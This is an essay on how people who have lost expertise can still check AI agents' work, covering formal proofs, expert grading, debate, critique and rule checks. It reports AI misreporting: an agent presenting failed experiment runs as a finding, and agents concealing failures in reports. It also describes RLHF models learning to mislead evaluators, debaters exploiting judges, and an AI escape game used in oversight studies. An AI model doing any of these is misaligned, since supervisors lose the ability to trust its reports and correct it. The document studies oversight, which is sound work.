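| Compare the work with an observable result | The payment that left the bank matches the tax due on the return | Access to the result, and an idea of what it should be |
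| Run an existing test | The state's filing site accepts the form and its totals | The ability to run the test, and some idea of what it covers |
| Check a source | The county rate matches the state's published table | Knowledge of which source applies, and the ability to read it |
| Check internal consistency | Taxable and exempt sales add up to total sales | Arithmetic, and a sense of which figures ought to agree |
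| Read the reasoning as an expert would | A delivery charge belongs among the taxable sales | Domain skill |

A supervisor who no longer knows what a correct result looks like can still check work by running an existing test, because the person who wrote the test had to know. But the test stays the same while the work changes, and a supervisor who has forgotten the subject may not notice that the test no longer covers what matters.

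Observable results, by contrast, often show conclusively whether the work was correct, but only long after it was approved. A state might discover an underpayment in an audit three years after the manager approved the return.

Checking a source works only if the supervisor opens it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can misrepresent a tool's output and write reports that conceal failures. If the agent's summary quotes a county rate "from the state's table", comparing the return with the summary only confirms that the agent copied its own figure correctly. Similarly, consistency checks expose contradictions but miss a mistake that the agent made the same way throughout.

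### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, the last step of checking can be done with almost no skill. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a computer checks each step of the proof against the rules of logic. The person running the check doesn't need to understand the mathematics. If the code compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it, the proof establishes the statement, unless the code contains a trick or Lean itself has a bug, as it did earlier in 2026.

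The supervisor still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

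Lean would eventually catch that slip, because no proof of a false statement would compile. A more dangerous slip produces a statement that is true but weaker than the one intended. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only exponents divisible by four would have a valid proof, since Fermat proved the case of four. A supervisor who knew only that the proof had compiled would not know that most of the theorem was missing.

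Something close to this happened in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI described the files only as code that went with the papers, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever there was code would be wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

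A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but the comparison becomes hard when the standard library lacks the necessary definitions. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports never meeting anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in that classification. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that it has been proved, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

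Even running the check can be difficult, for reasons unrelated to knowledge of the subject. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Later in October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the form without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI submitted Lean and informal versions of the proof to an outside committee of five experts, whose public statements show what they thought was left for people to do.

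In a statement dated November 3, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. It planned to release the Lean version first. Two days later, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the other 1,147 pages would wait.

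By November 25, the committee had checked this submission and reported on it. In a statement that day, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because the theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its result was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which proof checkers do not test for.

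A supervisor who had forgotten this physics but could still run Lean would have seen it accept the weaker theorem and had no reason to ask for a stronger one. To notice the gap, he would have needed to know what makes a theory a Yang–Mills theory. He would then have needed to turn that knowledge into a new formal test to close it.

The saving in skilled work is still enormous, because nobody had to follow every step of the argument to know that it was valid. With Fermat's Last Theorem, an expert can read the two-line statement and leave the 13 million lines of proof to the machine. People also probably remember what a theorem says for longer than they remember how to prove it, so the ability to judge the statement should be fairly durable. But that judgment can be difficult, and in the Yang–Mills case it took five leading specialists weeks.

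### Work that needs an expert reader

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on tasks from its own work and had the results graded by hand against the standard it expects of its staff.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

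One fault from that round shows what an expert reader contributes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Most of the checks in the table would have missed this. The 22 percent would have matched the logs, and a report can be consistent while misreading its own data. A reader had to suspect that so many blank answers came from a fault in the experiment. Someone who runs such experiments every week would probably think of the token budget quickly, while someone who used to run them might find the blanks odd without knowing where to look. Similarly, the airline pilots noticed that a heading was wrong but often could not say why.

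In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the staff standard. The six included the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on that index, but their hand-graded scores were 17 points apart, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to grade itself would not have revealed the problem.

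Benchmarks miss such faults partly because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. High scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model performs on work that takes an expert to check. A supervisor who checks less carefully because his agent runs on a top-ranked model is relying on evidence about the tasks where he needs the least help.

Epoch's graders applied their own organization's standard, so some of the faults they marked down may reflect house style. One model's cluttered chart, for instance, did not suit Epoch but might have satisfied another employer. But misreading a failed experiment as a discovery is an error by any employer's standard. None of the graders were deskilled, so the exercise shows what faults experts can find in such work but not how many a former expert would miss.

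### Shortcuts that feel like checking

Supervisors who lack the time or skill for an expert reading often judge work by signs that are easier to see. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as evidence that an AI's answer was accurate. Both signs used to carry some information, because a person who writes clearly about sales tax and cites the right statute has usually studied the subject. But a language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, and a citation is evidence only after someone has found the claim in the source.

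Experienced people take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues summarize research by Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) on software developers who trust an agent's plan, and trust code once it passes its unit tests (small automatic tests of single parts of a program). These developers had become distant enough from the code that even simple problems were hard to find and fix.

A plan is much shorter than the work, and reading it can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has done any harm. But the agent may depart from the plan when a step fails. If the plan for the tax return includes "apply current county rates", the supervisor can't tell from that line whether the agent will find the current table. Unit tests check the actual work, but only against the expectations of whoever wrote them. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the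 incorrect code will then pass.

Training can make these shortcuts less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 points on programming problems. Some of the trained models' incorrect programs passed tests that the evaluators had devised.

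Those models are long obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The mechanism is still a concern wherever developers train on human approval, because this removes the errors that people notice and can leave the ones they don't. This is a particular problem for a former expert. The finance manager learned to spot mistakes by reviewing his own work and that of junior colleagues, where missing pages and transposed digits were signs of unreliable work. An agent that no longer makes those mistakes may look more reliable to him than it is.

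### How many errors experts catch

Even people with current expertise miss many errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well 12 people with teaching experience could find errors in the output of an AI system that grades educational videos. The participants first watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

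Participants caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid, where a catch meant giving the score one of the two lowest agreement ratings. They gave the same low ratings to 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. Using the formula for sensitivity:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

That is lower than the 1.28 in the invented example of the manager who had spent two years away from his returns. Larger errors were easier to find. Participants caught 29 percent of the scores that were off by two points, 41 percent of those off by three and 55 percent of those off by four. With the same false-alarm rate, d′ rises from about 0.7 for two-point errors to about 1.4 for four-point errors.

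If such a reviewer checked 100 returns, 20 of them faulty, at these rates he would stop about nine of the faulty returns and eight of the sound ones. About 11 of the roughly 83 he approved would still be faulty, so the share of faulty returns would fall from 20 percent before review to a little over 13 percent among approved returns. With the same hit rate, the manager's chance of finding at least one of the 20 misclassified sales by sampling would drop from 64 percent to about 36 percent, because he would often miss the error in a sale he checked.

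These numbers should not be applied directly to other work. The participants were judging an AI's opinion of a video. Opinions about teaching differ, and the participants' own first scores agreed only moderately. One researcher, who had already seen the AI's comments, decided which scores were right, but the error detection results barely changed under four other ways of deciding this.

The errors in the experiment were easier to find than they would be in a tax office. The participants had already formed their own view of every video and could compare it with the AI's score, while the manager sees the agent's figure first. Dong and colleagues had also removed any planted error that a person could recognize only with outside knowledge of the subject.

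One of the videos contained a real error that viewers needed outside knowledge to catch. The narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division called meiosis, when it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The participants were experienced in teaching but were effectively novices on this point. Nothing in the video contradicted the mistake, so watching carefully could not have revealed it, but checking a biology textbook would have.

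### What the finance manager can still find

Likewise, the manager can find errors in the tax return that leave a mismatch somewhere he can look, but he will struggle to find those that don't.

The outdated county rate is in the first group. Suppose the firm sold $30,000 of equipment in a county that has raised its rate from 1 to 1.25 percent, and the agent used the old rate. The return is $75 short. The manager wouldn't notice the error in a one-page summary, but he can find it without remembering any rates, by comparing the return line by line with the state's current table. The comparison is tedious, but a spreadsheet could do most of it.

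He can also find missing sales, as long as they are in the ledger. He can add up the sales on all nine returns and compare the total with the firm's revenue for the month. If the agent left out a batch of invoices, the totals will differ, and he can see this without knowing whether those invoices were taxable. He can also compare the tax due with the tax that the firm collected from customers, but this won't catch a mistake that the agent also made when setting the tax on the invoices.

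The delivery charges are much harder to check. Suppose the firm billed $200,000 last month in a state with a 6 percent rate, including $8,000 for delivery, and only the delivery is exempt from tax. The correct tax is 6 percent of $192,000, or $11,520. The agent taxed the whole amount and got $12,000, so the firm will overpay by $480. The arithmetic is right, the rate matches the state's table and the sales match the ledger. If the firm made the same mistake when it charged its customers, the tax it collected also matches the return. The wrong return even looks tidier than the right one, because the tax is exactly 6 percent of total sales.

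A novice would have no reason to question this, but the manager may, because he probably remembers that states treat delivery differently, even if he has forgotten which state does what. That memory is enough to let him check the work against a source instead of relying on expert judgment. He can list the kinds of charge that used to give him trouble, such as delivery, installation and repairs, and look up each state's current rule for them, even where he feels sure of it. The list will not include any difficulty that arose after he stopped preparing returns.

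He can also test the agent against returns he prepared himself when his skill was intact, which is an advantage his successor will lack. He can give the agent the sales records for one of those months, without the finished return, and ask it to prepare the return under the rules of that time. If his old return left the delivery charges untaxed and the agent's version taxes them, the totals will differ by the tax on those charges. He can then trace the difference to specific invoices and look up the rule. This lets him still use part of his old skill, but the test covers only the kinds of sale the firm made then, and any mistake in his old return will carry over into the test.

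## Checking correctness with the help of debates and AI critics

The agent's mistake over delivery charges is hard for the finance manager to find because every figure he can look up agrees with the return. Scalable oversight methods use a second AI system, or further questions to the same one, to show him where to look. He then no longer has to decide whether the whole return is right. He might only have to read one page of state tax rules and decide whether it exempts the $8,000 the firm charged for delivery. That takes far less skill, as long as he has the right page and understands it.

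### What each method leaves to the person

In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and a person, called the judge, questions it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. Suppose the manager asks a consultant why the return taxes delivery, and it quotes a state rule that taxes every charge connected with a sale. The quotation is genuine, but the consultant leaves out the rule's next paragraph, which exempts delivery. The manager now has a narrower question, but he must still suspect that an exception exists and ask for it.

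Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives that job to a second AI. The manager starts with two answers, a tax bill of $12,000 and one of $11,520, and a different AI argues for each. Each AI writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. They then respond to each other, quoting rules and invoices, and the manager can ask questions before he chooses. The AI arguing for $11,520 needs the exemption to win, so it will probably quote it. The manager doesn't have to think of the exemption himself, but he does have to follow the argument, see that the exemption settles it, and notice if the reply misses the point. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

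A debate needs two answers, but with a tax return there is only one. AI critique can be used instead, with a second AI that reads the finished return and either agrees with it or points out a fault. If it points out a fault, the manager has to judge only whether that objection is true and whether it changes the tax. Critics sometimes invent problems, so he must be able to dismiss a false objection. A critic may also miss a fault, so he can't take a lack of objections as proof that the return is correct.

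Task-splitting divides the work into pieces small enough to judge one at a time. For a single sale on a tax return, the pieces might be what the firm sold, which state's rule applies, and whether that rule taxes the sale. Each piece is easier to judge than the whole return, but someone still has to judge whether the pieces cover everything and fit together. A small piece can also be hard to judge out of context. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

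### Sandwiching

Researchers can test such a method by sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues tried out. Non-experts work with the AI, experts grade the result, and the researchers revise the method and try again. They want a method dependable enough that non-experts get the right result the first time, with no expert to check it.

An oversight method can be judged by how much of the gap between non-experts' unaided score and experts' score it closes. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants answering exam questions from many subjects averaged 57 percent alone and 75 percent with an unreliable chat assistant, compared with an estimated 90 percent for experts. On questions about a story that they had only five minutes to read, the three figures were 49, 77 and 94 percent. Using the assistant therefore closed about 55 percent of the gap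 on the exam questions and 63 percent on the story.

The participants' techniques required little knowledge of the subject. They asked the assistant for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them from the start. They asked it about each option in a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, which exposed contradictions. For the story, they asked for a supporting quotation and then searched for it in the text. The finance manager could do much the same with a state's tax rules.

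Even with these techniques, some participants accepted confident, plausible-sounding false claims because they didn't know enough to doubt them. The group's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. The trial was also small, with results from four people on each task, and the researchers revealed the correct answer after every question, while a supervisor rarely gets such prompt feedback.

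### Debate against a single adviser

Experiments with human judges have since compared debate with consultancy. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted, with the genuine quotations marked. The 19 participants, most of them from a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question, but AI models did the arguing. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after training and testing.

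Two later experiments used no hidden text and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports how people judged claims about COVID-19. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments with 507 human judges on unfamiliar facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Of these judges, 92 read a debate and then judged the same claim again, and 80 questioned a single consultant. The others took part in variants, including group discussions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three rounds of at most 100 words each.

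| Experiment | Sessions or judges | Accuracy beforehand or unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 250 sessions | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 896 sessions | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 judges | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

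In all four, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. But they were right 84 to 88 percent of the time about the stories and only 58 percent of the time in the newest experiment. Much of this difference probably comes from what the judges lacked. Michael's and Khan's judges were good readers who had not seen the text, and the debaters could show them the decisive passage. The human debates revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, and that was usually enough. Carro's judges had to weigh two conflicting accounts of the facts with no shared text to check them against, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

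The manager's case resembles both. He can check a debater's quotations against the state's rules. But a tax rule may use a word like "delivery" in a special sense that he has forgotten, whereas a story's readers need only ordinary English.

In the newest experiment, 38 of the 92 judges chose the right statement before the debate, which is worse than guessing. This is not surprising, because the researchers wrote the false statements to be plausible and balanced the sample so that about half the judges held a mistaken belief about the general topic. After the debate, 53 judges were right, with 19 having switched to the right statement and four to the wrong one. An improvement that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but 53 out of 92 is still not reliably better than guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate moves people toward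 the truth, but it gives little support for leaving them to decide alone afterward.

Consultancy corrected 16 of its 80 judges and misled 18, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Someone who questions an agent about its own work may likewise become much more confident without becoming more accurate.

Confidence was more informative after a debate. In a pool that also included judges who went on to group discussion, those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right 75 percent of the time, versus 61 percent for the whole pool. A supervisor could therefore approve only the work he feels sure about and pass on the rest, although only about 28 percent of judgments met that threshold. Voting also helped. When the researchers sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46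 to 65 percent. Group discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

Carro and colleagues list several limits. The questions were simple and required no long chain of reasoning, and no domain experts verified the statements. The judges were members of the public recruited online.

### When the judge is much weaker than the AI

A supervisor's disadvantage grows when the agent improves or his own skill fades. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the effect of such gaps by having AI models of different strengths play both overseer and adversary. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. The models competed in debate, the party game Mafia, a search for malicious code hidden in a program, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer.

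They then used the fitted curves to estimate how likely a chain of oversight is to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next, and every check must succeed. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for hidden code and 9.4 percent for the escape game. The chances were lower for stronger systems.

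Debate did best partly because stronger debaters were no better at beating the judge, while stronger judges were better at finding the truth. This is encouraging for overseeing increasingly capable AI, but less encouraging about deskilling, because the outcome depends on the judge's ability. However, no humans took part, and a model's general ability is not the same as a person's skill at a job.

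*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of training labels, the verdicts of right or wrong that developers use to reward a model. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic of similar strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

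Adding the critic improved the labels in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when only the solver argued its case. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one of the two combinations that did not improve, reviewers found that without a critic, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to 16 to 31 percent, as the judge began to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

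People could easily do the same. If the manager receives a note that a second AI found no problems, he may approve the return without opening the rules, and the critic will have made his review worse. It would be better for the critic to name the rule and the invoices it relied on, so that he knows what to open.

The experiments also suggest that the manager would not need a long debate. The critic's opening statement gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed almost no verdicts. A single critique suits an office better than a formal debate, since one agent can prepare the return, another can criticize it, and the manager can check the criticism. But one round may not be enough for every human judge. Michael and colleagues found that people often went wrong because they stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

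Using a smaller AI as the judge is not a safe solution either. When Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

### What five checks are worth

A supervisor who understands only part of the work can still ask for several small checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when these checks give real protection. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but possibly dishonest prover. The supervisor keeps one claim fixed, asks the AI for details, and compares each with something he can verify. He rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

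Suppose the return is wrong, and any one check has a 0.4 chance of passing anyway. If the checks are independent, the chance that the return passes all five is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01024,

or about 1 percent. A check that misses two faulty returns in five would be useless alone, but five of them would stop 99 percent. Strict independence is not essential. It is enough that each check's chance of passing a false claim stays at or below 0.4 whatever happened in the earlier ones, and however the AI answers.

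Missing knowledge can break that condition. Suppose the manager has forgotten that some states treat delivery separately. He checks whether the rate is current, the sales match the ledger, the arithmetic is right, the form is the right one and the payment matches. All five checks pass. If every check depends on the same missing knowledge, they all pass or fail together, so five give no more assurance than one.

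A partial overlap is almost as bad. If 30 percent of faulty returns contain a fault that none of his checks can reveal, and each check passes one in seven of the others, a single check still passes 40 percent of faulty returns (0.30 + 0.70 × 1/7 = 0.40). Five checks together pass just over 30 percent, because they catch nearly all the other faulty returns but cannot catch that 30 percent. Testing his checks one at a time would not distinguish this case from the one where five checks leave 1 percent.

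The person can also carry out a check wrongly, for instance by reading the rate for the wrong county. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and c the chance that he does it properly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.4 and c = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46.

| Situation | Faulty returns that pass one check | Faulty returns that pass five |
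|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, done properly | 40% | 1% |
| Independent, but he botches one check in ten | 46% | 2% |
| Independent, but he botches every second check | 70% | 17% |
| 30% of faulty returns have a fault no check can reveal | 40% | 30% |
| Every check depends on the same missing knowledge | 40% | 40% |

Occasional mistakes in checking do little to weaken this procedure, but a shared blind spot ruins it. Mistakes can also cause a sound return to fail. If the supervisor does nine checks in ten properly, a sound return is guaranteed only a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five, even when the AI supplies everything he asks for. Adding more checks lowers that guaranteed chance further.

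One way to get a figure like 0.4 is to list everything that must be true if the claim is true, and then check items from the list at random. The paper's example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the list has 100 requirements and only one is violated, a random check has a 1 percent chance of finding it. An organizer who does 90 percent of checks properly would need more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5 percent. The organizer must write the list before talking to the AI, so that the AI's answers can't influence which questions are asked. For the manager, writing the list is the part that takes skill, because he will leave out any rule he has forgotten.

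No one has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. The paper includes simulations in which one AI questioned another, though without the formal rules for choosing and counting checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones. One possible explanation in the paper is that the questioner lacked the knowledge to test difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A supervisor who lacked that knowledge could ask many questions and still learn nothing about whether the answer was right.

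### Whether judges reward persuasiveness

The main objection to debate is that a judge who can't recognize the truth will choose whichever side argues better. Training AIs to win debates may then make them more persuasive but no more honest. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval has already made models better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct. Defenders reply that a debater, unlike a lone adviser, faces an opponent who can expose false claims.

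Khan and colleagues tested this reply. They had models write several versions of each argument and picked the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Debaters were more convincing when they argued for the right answer, and that advantage grew as they became more persuasive. A lone consultant gained more from persuasiveness when it argued for the wrong answer.

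Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges when they compared GPT-4 with much more skilled human debaters. Judges' accuracy in debates was 78 percent with GPT-4 and 84 percent with people, but in consultancies it was 80 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent with people. The skilled consultants were more dangerous because judges were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as measured by d′. Judges rejected 87 percent of the wrong answers that GPT-4 argued for and 26 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They rejected only 60 percent of the wrong answers that human consultants argued for, and the overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 12 percent of the right ones, so d′ was about 1.4. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and agents today argue far better, so the results with human consultants are probably closer to what a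 supervisor now faces.

This is good evidence that an opponent helps against one-sided persuasion, at least where the judge can see genuine quotations. But the opponent has to find the flaw, and the judge has to notice when it is pointed out. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, and often found more than one cause. In 46 percent, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38 percent, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25 percent the judge stopped after a single round. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only 8 percent. Inattention may be a greater danger to a busy supervisor than eloquence, and requiring him to read at least one reply before deciding would add little work.

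An opponent also can't expose what it doesn't know. Khan's and Carro's experiments ran debates between copies of the same model. This arrangement takes the fewest resources but is also the most likely to give both sides the same blind spots. If a state changed its delivery rule last month and neither debater has the new version, the manager will hear them argue about the old one. Engels and colleagues also raise the possibility that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

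Training on debates has had mixed results so far. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They cite another, by Kenton and colleagues (2026), in which debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Debaters seem to gain less from persuasion when they face an opponent, but they still gain something.

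### People who once had the skill

None of these studies tested deskilled experts. Their human judges were students, paid annotators and members of the public, who knew little about the subject or had not seen the text. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each of two tasks and excluded one from each group's results, because those two scored 84 and 89 percent unaided, better than the AI. That made sense for a study of people who lack a skill, but sandwiching studies might for the same reason exclude former experts who still remember a good deal.

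A former expert often remembers a rule, rightly or wrongly, so the nearest evidence comes from judges who already held a belief. Carro and colleagues reported results separately for people whose general belief about the topic was right or wrong. After a debate, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20 to 44 percent among the 45 people who began with the wrong belief, and from 62 to 70 percent among the 47 who began with the right one. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. If the manager resembles the people who began with the wrong belief, a debate could correct many of his outdated memories and still leave him wrong more often than right.

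A single adviser may be worse than a debate for a supervisor whose memory is sound. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the accuracy of people with mainstream views on COVID-19 fell from 63 to 56 percent after they consulted a single AI adviser, while a similar group's accuracy rose from 64 to 71 percent after a debate. A confident agent could likewise talk a manager out of the correct belief that a state exempts delivery.

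Those beliefs were probably easier to change than the manager's would be. Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know well, partly because people cling less to beliefs about unfamiliar subjects. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges started with no strong opinion, so their results don't show how debate works on someone who has one. The manager's beliefs about delivery charges come from years of filing returns that the states accepted. That experience might help him see which objection matters, or it might lead him to dismiss a correct one because he remembers the old rule so clearly.

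## Checking work against written rules

A supervisor who has lost his skill can still check work against some written rules, because he can read the rule and compare it with the record of what the agent did. The manager may misremember how a state taxes delivery, but he can reread his own firm's tax policy.

Suppose one clause of the policy requires two signatures on any payment above $10,000. If the agent prepares a payment of $12,000, anyone who can read the bank's approval log can tell whether two people signed it. This is a crisp rule, because anyone can tell from its wording and the record whether the agent followed it. Another clause requires staff to take reasonable care when they classify sales. No log shows whether they did, so someone has to decide what a careful preparer would have done with these sales and whether the agent did it. This is an interpretive rule, because applying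 it takes a judgment about what the words mean or what the agent should have done.

Even a crisp rule can need interpretation in unusual cases. If the agent pays the $12,000 in two installments of $6,000, neither payment is above the limit. Whoever wrote the clause wanted a second look at large sums and would probably still want two signatures, but the text doesn't settle whether they are required. Checking work against a crisp rule also reveals little about whether the work is correct, since two people can sign a payment that is $480 too high.

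### How often people agree

If a rule takes no domain skill to apply, a newcomer who has only the text should reach the same verdicts as the person who wrote it. Glass and Miron came close to testing this in *COMPORCA* (2026). They sorted 4.2 million AI training examples by whether each reply delivered what the user had asked for, which they call "compliance". An AI model did most of the labeling. To check it, Glass labeled 450 examples by hand using a codebook, a written guide to applying the definition. A volunteer from outside the project, with the codebook and 15 minutes of coaching, then independently labeled 150 of the same examples. The two people agreed on 96.7 percent of them.

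The codebook settles cases that people could reasonably decide either way. For example, a reply that a multiple-choice question can't be answered counts as delivering an answer only if the question offers "not enough information" as an option and the reply picks it.

People who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieved:

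κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 50 percent, so κ = (0.967 − 0.50) / 0.50 ≈ 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa does not measure accuracy, since two people can make the same mistake. Glass also wrote the codebook, and according to the paper, the result shows only that both people applied the codebook's definition consistently.

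Agreement was much lower in a study of company policies. In Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), AI agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy for each business. Im and a colleague read 120 of the 2,160 conversations and answered three yes-or-no questions about each. They agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in 65.0 percent of the conversations they read, the lowest rate for the three questions.

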